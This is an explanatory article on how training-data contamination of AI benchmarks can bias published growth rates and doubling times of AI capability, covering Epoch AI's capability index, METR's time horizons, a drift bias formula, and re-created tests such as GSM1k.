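# Contamination uncertainty in estimates of how fast AI capability grows

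## Growth rates, doubling times and what their published intervals cover

Researchers usually track progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as science questions with known answers or bugs in real software to repair, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers run each new model on the benchmark and plot the share of tasks it gets right against its release date. The growth rate is the slope of measured capability against release date, and much of the debate over how fast AI is advancing is about how large that rate is.

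A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Two research organisations publish measures that can cover longer periods. Epoch AI's capability index gives each model one number, fitted jointly to its scores on many benchmarks. METR publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. For example, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, so it succeeds roughly half the time on a software task that takes a professional 4 minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

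The index has lately risen roughly linearly, so its growth rate is measured in index points per year. Time horizons grow exponentially, so their growth rate is measured in doublings per year. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by that rate. For example, a horizon that doubles three times a year has a doubling time of 4 months and grows eightfold in a year.

Both rulers depend on test scores, which contamination can raise. Contamination means that test questions, answers or close copies of them were in a model's training data. Inflation is the part of a measured score or capability estimate that is due to contamination. If inflation changes from one generation of models to the next, the measured growth rate is wrong. Drift is the yearly change in inflation, in the same unit as the growth rate. Published growth rates usually carry an interval, but the interval generally doesn't allow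 for drift because of how statisticians build intervals.

### Standard errors and two kinds of interval

An estimate from limited data would differ somewhat if someone repeated the work with other tasks or models. This variation is called sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size and is the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined repetitions.

Epoch AI's September 2026 trend analysis lists 13 models that each set a new high on the index when they came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An ordinary least-squares line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year, and the scatter around the line implies a standard error of about 0.6 points a year.

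A confidence interval expresses the standard error as a range. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions, and when the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the range extends about two standard errors to either side. For the 13 Epoch scores, the 90% interval is roughly 13 to 15.3 points a year. Where no simple formula exists, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the estimate, repeat both steps thousands of times, and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

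A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before using the data (the prior), then updates it with the data to get a second distribution (the posterior). A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the posterior probability, so the quantity has a 90% probability of lying in that range, given the data and the assumptions. Most people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

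Both kinds of interval depend on the assumption that the equations behind them are correct. An error that the equations omit does not widen the interval, however large the error is. More data of the same kind does not correct the error, because the interval narrows around a value that is just as far off.

### How Epoch AI gets its interval

The raw material of the index is a table of scores with AI models down the side and benchmarks across the top. Most of its cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. In the data behind the earlier version that Ho and colleagues published, 179 models and 38 benchmarks yielded 1,324 scores, under a fifth of the possible pairs. Epoch AI bridges the gaps by assuming that every model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, that every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and that these three numbers fix the expected score:

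$$\mu_{m,b} = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

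Epoch treats each observed score as a random draw around the expected score, with standard deviation $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$. This standard deviation is largest when the expected score is 50%, where it equals $\sigma_b$, and shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0 or 100%. Epoch estimates a separate $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark from the data. The priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the scores. The fit doesn't use models' release dates. It produces thousands of draws from the posterior, each with a full set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch reports each model's mean capability across these draws and uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as the 90% credible interval.

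The last step is to fix the scale, which the equation leaves open. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore rescales and shifts every draw so that GPT-5 has the value 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the value 130. These two models then have no error by construction, and any other model's interval covers only the uncertainty in its position relative to them. The effect is visible in the September data, where GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, has one 6.4 points wide.

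Epoch AI calculates the growth rate separately and more simply, by fitting a straight line through the models that led the index at release. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch put the rate at about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The leading models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. To get the interval on each rate, Epoch refits the line in 500 bootstrap samples of the index and takes the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes. The scatter of individual models around the line goes into a separate, wider band, which is a forecast range for the next leading model and not a measure of uncertainty in the growth rate.

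Earlier rates on the same kind of scale are close to this one. As of December 2025, Epoch AI's dashboard *Machine Learning Trends* gave a rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Ho and colleagues had fitted the same logistic equation by least squares, in different units, and found 0.55 units a year with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also derived a conversion from their capability estimates to METR's time horizons, horizon $= \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$. With this conversion, 0.55 units a year gives a horizon doubling time of about 4 months, and the ends of the interval give about 5.0 and 3.4 months. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the 3.69, which comes from a fit that left 15% of the variation in log horizons unexplained.

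### How METR gets its interval

METR's scale starts with people. For the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one-second choices to projects of about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock. The human time $t$ of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a logistic curve for that model linked its success to human time:

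$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta_m(\log h_m - \log t)\big)$$

When $t$ equals $h_m$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h_m$ is the time horizon. $\beta_m$ determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The equation closely resembles Epoch's, with the large difference that it uses human time as the measure of difficulty, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the AI scores.

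Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth rate by regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date. They calculated its interval with a three-level bootstrap, which draws task families (groups of similar tasks, such as crosswords of several sizes), then tasks within those families, then single attempts at the tasks. Across 10,000 such samples, they found a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. This is equivalent to 1.7 doublings a year, with an interval from 1.5 (at 249 days) to 2.1 (at 171 days).

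The interval on the trend is much tighter than the interval on any one model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kwa and colleagues explain the difference by the correlation of errors. If a sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises by a similar factor. On the logarithmic scale the whole line moves up and its slope barely changes. (Equal inflation in every model would cancel in the same way, but drift would not.)

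In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, for a total of 228. It also re-estimated 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR describes this as progress about 20% more rapid, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time. The growth rate rose by about 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year.

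*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates current, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of November 2026, that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

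### What the intervals include and what they omit

Epoch, METR (Kwa and colleagues) and Ho and colleagues published intervals for their trends that, expressed as growth rates, extend roughly 15 to 30% to either side of the central figure. Epoch reports 90% intervals, and the other two report 95% intervals. If errors are bell-shaped, a 95% interval is about a fifth wider than a 90% interval from the same data, so a fair comparison has to adjust for this.

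METR's interval covers uncertainty from the sampling of tasks and from random variation between repeated attempts. Epoch's covers noise in benchmark scores and the resulting uncertainty about difficulties and slopes. Both intervals leave out more sources of uncertainty than they include, and there is evidence of how large some of the omitted ones are.

METR's January revision exposed a source of uncertainty that its bootstrap intervals don't cover. METR explains that the bootstrap describes the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. The new doubling time of 131 days fell just inside the old interval, but the old and new sets share most of their tasks, so sampling error alone should have moved the estimate much less. The horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR says the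 added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap only resamples the existing tasks, so its interval doesn't account for adding tasks of a different kind.

The published intervals also don't account for the choice of period. On the new task set, METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR gives no interval for the second figure, which is well below the lower end of the first figure's interval. Neither figure is an error, since they cover different periods, but a reader who sees only one rate and its interval can't tell how much the rate depends on the starting date.

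METR's analysis treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the 228 tasks, this time is an expert's estimate because valid timings were missing. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The intervals on the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Leaving out this uncertainty therefore seems to matter little for the growth rate. However, the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

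METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but a doubling in the flat stretch represents a smaller gain in ability than a doubling elsewhere, and no interval on the doubling time reflects that difference.

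Neither set of equations has a term for inflation. Kwa and colleagues kept most of METR's tasks private to make it less likely that AI developers would train on them, by accident or on purpose. This lowers the likely amount of inflation, but any that remains becomes part of $h_m$. Epoch's index draws partly on scores that outside groups collected on well-known benchmarks, and its fit can treat inflation only as noise or as capability. If a model has an inflated score on a single benchmark, the fit can attribute the excess to noise, and the interval may widen a little. If a model's scores are inflated on most of its benchmarks, they are consistent with one another, so the fit assigns the model a higher capability $C_m$, with an interval about as narrow as uninflated scores would have produced.

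## How inflated scores change an estimated growth rate

The effect of contamination on a growth rate depends on how inflation varies with release date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise, and they count contamination as part of the bias. The same breakdown works for Epoch AI's index and for the logarithm of METR's time horizons:

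$$Y_m = C_m + I_m + e_m$$

Here $Y_m$ is the measured capability of model $m$, $C_m$ is its true capability, $I_m$ is its inflation, and $e_m$ is its sampling error. For time horizons, the logarithm has base 2, so one unit is one doubling.

### The bias formula

An ordinary least-squares line through the measurements has the slope

$$\hat g = \sum_m w_m Y_m, \qquad w_m = \frac{t_m - \bar t}{\sum_k (t_k - \bar t)^2}$$

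where $t_m$ is the release date in years and $\bar t$ is the average release date. Because the slope is a weighted sum of the measurements, it splits into the same parts as they do:

$$\hat g = \sum_m w_m C_m + \sum_m w_m I_m + \sum_m w_m e_m = g + d + \text{sampling error}$$

The first sum is the true growth rate $g$, and the second is the drift $d$, the slope of inflation on release date. On average, the measured growth rate therefore equals the true growth rate plus the drift. This holds even if inflation doesn't follow a straight line, in which case $d$ is the slope of the best-fitting line through it.

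The formula applies exactly to METR's method, because METR estimates each model's horizon separately and, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, uses release dates only to fit the trend line. Inflation in one model's scores therefore changes only that model's horizon, which then affects the growth rate through the trend line. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so an inflated score can also change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, but its last step is still to fit a straight line.

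A steady drift cannot be detected from a plot of capability against release date. True growth of 14 index points a year without drift produces the same points as true growth of 12 with a drift of 2, so the scatter around the line and the standard error are also the same. Irregular inflation, which raises one model's score but not the next, adds scatter and so widens an interval based on that scatter. Measuring the drift requires other evidence, such as scores on a re-created test (a new test that matches an old one in content and difficulty, and which models cannot have seen).

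### Constant, rising and falling inflation

Suppose an analyst measures growth of 14 index points a year over two years, and that score inflation changes steadily over the period. The table gives the true growth rate in three cases.

| Inflation of the earliest model | Inflation of the latest model | Drift per year | True growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 points | 0 | 14 points |
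| 1 point | 5 points | +2 points | 12 points |
| 5 points | 1 point | −2 points | 16 points |

If contamination inflates every model's estimated capability by the same amount, the estimates are too high but the estimated growth rate is still right. Esposito and Zhang write that contamination makes the apparent rate of progress diverge from the actual one, but this is true only if the amount of inflation changes.

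In practice, large errors in level can have little effect on growth. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human task times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, put the horizons at 80% success about ten times lower than METR had. People who work with METR questioned the size of that gap, but even a gap that large would shift the forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend line. Neither error comes from contamination, but the formula applies to any error that adds to measured capability.

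If score inflation rises from one generation of models to the next, the measured growth rate is too high. A modelling mistake by METR had this effect. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting it had lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and those of earlier models by less, so the old trend was slightly too steep.

If inflation falls over time, contaminated scores make progress look slower than it is, because earlier models' scores are inflated more than later ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports a possible case on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The gap between models' fix rates with and without contamination fell from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. *BenchChecker* interprets this as better generalisation, but part of the fall could be a ceiling effect, since a model that fixes nearly every bug will have similar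 scores on almost any selection of them.

### When a claim of acceleration is biased

Researchers who claim an acceleration compare two growth rates. If the earlier period has true growth $g_1$ and drift $d_1$, and the later one $g_2$ and $d_2$, the measured change is

$$(g_2 + d_2) - (g_1 + d_1) = (g_2 - g_1) + (d_2 - d_1)$$

If score inflation changes at the same rate in both periods, it cancels out when we compare the two growth rates. Contamination creates a false acceleration only if inflation began to rise faster, or to fall more slowly, in the later period.

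Epoch AI has estimated that the leading models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. If drift, the yearly growth in score inflation, was 2 points throughout, the true rates were about 6 and 13. The increase is still 7 points, but the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 2.2 instead of the measured 1.9. A statement that progress "nearly doubled in pace" therefore depends on drift even when drift is constant.

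Drift may have changed in 2024. The acceleration roughly coincides with the first reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on tasks and reward it for success. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A real acceleration confined to checkable tasks would produce this pattern. An increase in drift would also produce it if the new training material contained more close copies of test questions, because most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks. The timing alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

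METR's data have a similar weakness that does not involve contamination. In its January task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. Only recent models succeed at many tasks of that length, so a systematic error in the estimates would mainly affect the recent part of the trend and change its slope. METR (2026) acknowledges in a January note on the limits of time horizons that it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 for this reason.

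### From test scores to index points

Studies of contamination usually report inflation in percentage points of a test score, while the growth rate is in index points or doublings. The conversion follows from Epoch AI's logistic curve. For a benchmark with slope $\alpha$ on which a model scores $p$, one extra index point of capability raises the expected score by $\alpha p(1-p)$. Inflation of $\Delta p$ in the score is therefore worth

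$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\Delta p}{\alpha\, p\,(1-p)}$$

index points. With Epoch AI's slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, four percentage points at a score of 50% are worth $0.04 / (0.08 \times 0.25) = 2$ index points. At a score of 90% they are worth $0.04 / (0.08 \times 0.09)$, or about 5.6. On ARC-AGI, with its steeper slope of 0.21, the same four percentage points are worth about 0.8 and 2.1.

The difference arises because the curve flattens near the top, where a model needs a large gain in capability for a small gain in score. Constant score inflation can therefore produce drift. If a model series climbs from 50% to 90% on a WeirdML-like benchmark in two years, with four percentage points of inflation throughout, the inflation in index points rises from 2 to 5.6, a drift of 1.8 points a year on that benchmark alone. The flattening also means that the shrinking discrepancy in *BenchChecker* need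 not reflect an equal fall in inflated capability.

The formula is a shortcut for small inflation. For large inflation it is safer to work from the curve itself:

$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{obs}}}{1-p_{\text{obs}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}}\right]$$

Suppose a model scores 95% on a benchmark but would have scored 75% without contamination. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.08 per index point, contamination raises the model's estimated capability by 23 index points. A linear approximation, which divides the 20-percentage-point score difference by the curve's gradient at the observed score, gives 53 index points.

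For time horizons, $\beta_m$ takes the place of $\alpha$, and dividing by $\log 2$ converts the result to doublings. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta_m$ of about 0.6. If contamination adds four percentage points to the success rate on tasks near the 50% horizon, it lengthens the estimated horizon by nearly 0.4 doublings, or about 30%.

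### How an index dilutes inflation

A model's index value combines scores from several benchmarks, so inflation on one has only a partial effect. If ten benchmarks had equal weight and contamination added 5.6 index points on one, the index value would rise by 0.56. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which limits the influence of any single benchmark.

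The weights aren't equal, however. With the noise that Epoch assumes, and with difficulties and slopes held fixed, a benchmark's weight in a model's capability is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\, p_b (1-p_b)}{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise. Steep benchmarks with little noise count most, and a benchmark on which the model scores near 0 or 100% counts little. The factor $p_b(1-p_b)$ appears here as a multiplier and in the conversion as a divisor, so the two largely cancel. Take ten benchmarks with a slope of 0.08 and equal noise, and let the model score 50% on nine of them. Four percentage points of inflation on the tenth raise the index value by about 0.20 points if the score there is 50%, and by about 0.21 if it is 90%. The large conversion factor near the ceiling matters mainly for models that are near the ceiling on most of their benchmarks.

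Adding benchmarks also doesn't dilute the effect of widespread contamination. If contamination inflates the score on every benchmark by the equivalent of 3 index points, the weighted average is inflated by 3 points, however many benchmarks there are.

The effect of a single contaminated benchmark depends on which models were trained on it. If all of them were, the fit mostly lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and hardly changes the estimated capabilities. If only the newer models were, no single difficulty value fits both groups, so some of the inflation raises the newer models' estimated capabilities and the rest remains as a gap between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found such gaps on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily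 for code. Contamination could produce the same pattern, so such a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't show the cause.

Refitting the index to cleaned scores can hide the correction to the growth rate, because Epoch AI always sets the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 20 points. If GPT-5's scores were more inflated than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, removing the inflation would shrink the estimated gap in raw capability between them, but the rescaling would stretch that gap back to 20 points and stretch every other distance too. Each point would then represent less raw capability, which would make the corrected growth rate look larger. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the original conversion from raw capability to index points.

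### One model's weight in the slope

Inflation $I_m$ in one model's score changes the estimated growth rate by $w_m I_m$, where $w_m$ is that model's weight in the bias formula. The weight is zero for a model with the average release date, positive for later models and negative for earlier ones, so inflation in an early model's score lowers the estimated growth rate.

In a series of nine models released at three-month intervals over two years, the squared distances from the average date add up to 3.75, so the last model has a weight of $1/3.75$, or 0.27. Inflating that model's score by 3 index points raises the estimated growth rate by 0.8 points a year. The same inflation in the first model lowers the estimate by 0.8, and in the fifth model it has no effect.

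For $n$ models at equal intervals over $T$ years, the weight of the last one is

$$w_{\text{last}} = \frac{6(n-1)}{T\,n\,(n+1)}$$

which is roughly $6/(Tn)$ when there are many models. Long trends are therefore much less sensitive to a single model. METR comments in its January note that it hardly matters for the long-run slope whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That is a sixfold difference, or 2.6 doublings. But in a trend of 17 evenly spaced models over six years, roughly the size of METR's original one, it would change the growth rate by only about 0.14 doublings a year.

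Inflated scores affect recent trends over short periods more. In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in both directions. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop of 0.74 doublings would lower the estimated growth rate by 0.2 doublings a year if Opus 4.6 were the last of the nine models above.

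METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of these tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did. The evidence is mostly against contamination as the cause. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR found no sign of memorisation in its own simple checks, and the model also does well on other tasks of the same type. METR suspects that the drop instead shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon. The effect on the estimated growth rate is the same whatever caused the drop.

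### Errors that more models do not remove

It is tempting to think that inflation will average out if an analyst includes enough models. That works only for the part that differs independently from one model to the next. Each model's inflation can be written as

$$I_m = a + d\,(t_m - \bar t) + u_m$$

where $a$ is the average level, $d$ is the drift and $u_m$ is the model's own deviation. The level cancels in the slope. If the deviations and sampling errors are independent between models, with a combined variance of $s^2$, and the analyst's uncertainty about drift is independent of both, the variance of the growth rate is

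$$\text{Var}(\hat g - g) = \frac{s^2}{\sum_m (t_m - \bar t)^2} + \text{Var}(d)$$

The denominator of the first term grows with every model added away from the average date. Quadrupling the number of models over the same period cuts that term to a quarter and halves the standard error it implies. The second term does not change, because drift is a single unknown number that affects every model, including new ones, in proportion to its release date.

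Drift is likely to be shared in this way because developers take much of their training data from the same public web. If copies of a test spread online, the test is more likely to be in the training data of every developer's later models.

### Why a doubling time has a lopsided interval

The bias formula adds and subtracts growth rates, and it doesn't work on doubling times. Removing a drift of 0.4 doublings a year from a measured rate of 1.7 lengthens the doubling time from 7.1 to 9.2 months. Removing the same drift from a rate of 4 lengthens it from 3.0 to only 3.3 months. An analyst should therefore correct the growth rate before converting it to a doubling time.

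Converting a growth rate to a doubling time also changes the shape of the interval. The doubling time in months is $12/g$, where $g$ is in doublings a year, so a fall in the growth rate lengthens it by more than an equal rise shortens it. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which extends 0.8 months above the estimate and 0.6 months below it. In doublings a year, the same result is 2.8, with an almost symmetric interval of about 2.4 to 3.2.

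This skew grows as the interval widens. Growth of 3 doublings a year, give or take 1, means a doubling time of 3 to 6 months, with a central value of 4. If the uncertainty is 2 doublings either way, the range is 2.4 to 12 months. If the interval for growth reaches zero, the doubling time has no upper limit. When the whole interval is positive, dividing 12 by its ends and median gives the corresponding doubling times in months, but the average doubling time is somewhat longer than 12 divided by the average growth rate.

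### A constructed example

A constructed example lets us compare ways of handling drift on the same numbers. In it, an analyst has measured time horizons for a series of leading models and found a growth rate of 3.0 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval is $3.0 \pm 1.96 \times 0.20$, or 2.61 to 3.39 doublings a year. The doubling time is 4.0 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 4.6.

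The interval covers only sampling error. The analyst also thinks that inflation has been rising by about 0.4 doublings a year, with an uncertainty (standard deviation 0.3) that is independent of the sampling error. Over two years, a drift of 0.4 would overstate the newest model's horizon by 0.8 doublings (a factor of about 1.7) more than the oldest model's.

If the analyst's belief follows a normal distribution, drift lies between −0.2 and 1.0 doublings a year with 95% probability. Drift has a 9% chance of being below zero, in which case the measured growth rate is too low. The measured rate is close to METR's figure of 2.8 doublings a year for models since 2023, but the drift is assumed, not estimated for any real set of models.

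## Deciding how much inflation is plausible

To allow for contamination in an interval, an analyst needs a plausible range for drift. The most direct evidence comes from re-created tests, where a model's drop in score from the old test to the new one (the gap) roughly estimates inflation in percentage points. Researchers also look for signs that a model has seen a test, but a model can have seen a test without gaining much from it.

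### Gaps between old and new tests

OpenAI published GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, in 2021, and by 2024 the leading models scored around 90% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a re-creation of the test with 1,205 new problems. They paid people to write the problems without help from language models, and set the number of solution steps for each one so that the mix of easy and hard problems would match the original. They dropped every problem on which a second person reached a different answer, and dropped more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

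Of the 63 models run on both tests, Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model, had the largest gap, with 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing. GPT-4o's gap was 0.2 points, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on GSM1k.

The sampling error of a gap depends on the sizes of the two tests. If a model scores $p_{\text{old}}$ on $n_{\text{old}}$ questions and $p_{\text{new}}$ on $n_{\text{new}}$ questions, the standard error is

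$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{n_{\text{new}}}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and the new test has 1,205, so the standard error of the gap between a model's two scores is 2.0 points if it scores about 50% on both tests and 1.2 points if it scores about 90%. GPT-4o's 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 2.2 points, so its gap is compatible with two points of inflation. The interval for Yi-6B-Chat is roughly 4 to 12 points, but this somewhat overstates the evidence for inflation because Yi-6B-Chat has the largest of 63 gaps. With standard errors of this size, the largest gap could easily be about 4 points even if no model's score were inflated.

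The choice of prompt adds variation that the formula leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues changed the example problems in the prompt and the answer format, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 6.2 to 2.3 points, and the gap for the base version of Llama 3 70B fell from 1.1 to −3.4.

GSM1k is also of little use for current models. Its makers committed to publishing all of it by June 2025, so the training data of later models may include it too.

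### A gap mixes inflation with difficulty

New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. The gap for model $m$ is therefore

$$G_m = I_m + D_m + e_m$$

where $I_m$ is the inflation, $D_m$ is the drop that the model would show without contamination because the new questions are harder for it, and $e_m$ is sampling error. More questions shrink $e_m$ but leave $D_m$ as it is.

A study of image recognition shows how large $D_m$ can be. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. The results did not fit overfitting, even though researchers had tuned models against the old test set for years. Overfitting would have shrunk the lead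 of the better models on the new photographs, but their lead grew. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how the new photographs were matched to the old ones. Recht and colleagues had asked several people whether each photograph showed the object in its label, then picked new photographs with the same shares of agreement as the old ones. With only a few people per photograph, that share is a noisy measure of how easy the photograph is. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so a new photograph with a high share was more likely to have got it by chance, and the chosen photographs were harder than their shares suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points (give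 or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The same bias can arise whenever two tests are matched on a noisy measure of difficulty, such as the number of solution steps in GSM1k. Here, though, the error may run the other way and make the new test easier. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems written for GSM1k passed a check by a second solver, which probably removed some hard problems along with the faulty ones. An easier new test would explain why several leading models have negative gaps, and it would also hide a little inflation.

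Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways how well GSM1k matches GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The variation between people implies a standard error of about 0.4 on that difference, so the new problems could be slightly harder or considerably easier. Two models that predate GSM8K also scored similarly on both tests, but one of them, GPT-2, solves under 1% of either, so its scores are almost no evidence of how the tests compare for a model that solves 90%.

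Test makers could avoid the matching problem by setting aside a random fraction of the questions when they build a test and releasing that fraction separately, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends. A random split makes the two parts equally hard on average, so $D_m$ is just more sampling error. This only works for unpublished tests.

Some researchers instead compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, an approach that *Test of Time* (2025) describes. This approach needs no specially written test, but exam setters and programmers don't keep difficulty constant from year to year, so $D_m$ remains.

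### Altered questions

Several studies from 2026 alter existing questions, which takes less work than writing a new test. MaxxBench, for example, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13 and 16 points are far larger than any in GSM1k. However, with 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop could be as high as 6 or 7 points, though repeated trials on the same tasks should reduce it. Some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

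Opoku and Banahene (2026) tried to measure that extra difficulty in *CleanScore*. They took 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and had a language model reword each one twice without changing the answer. They did the same with 100 questions they had written themselves and never published. No model can have memorised those, so any gap between scores on the original and reworded versions must come from the rewording or from chance. Rewording alone can have a large effect. They cite a re-analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

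None of the five small open models in the study did clearly better on the original wording than on rewordings. Opoku and Banahene then tested whether their method could detect contamination. They trained four small models on 100 of the GSM8K questions and compared the results with 100 questions left out of training. Training raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewordings that were not used. Comparing original and reworded questions would therefore reveal only 6 of the 25 points. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the gain, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

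If that share held elsewhere, an analyst would have to multiply a gap on reworded questions by about four to get the full inflation. The factor would be two at the lower end of the interval, and the upper end sets no limit on it. The models had under 2 billion parameters and had just been trained on the questions three times, so the factor for a large model is unknown. Entirely new questions, like those in GSM1k, don't miss inflation in this way, because a memorised answer doesn't help with a different problem.

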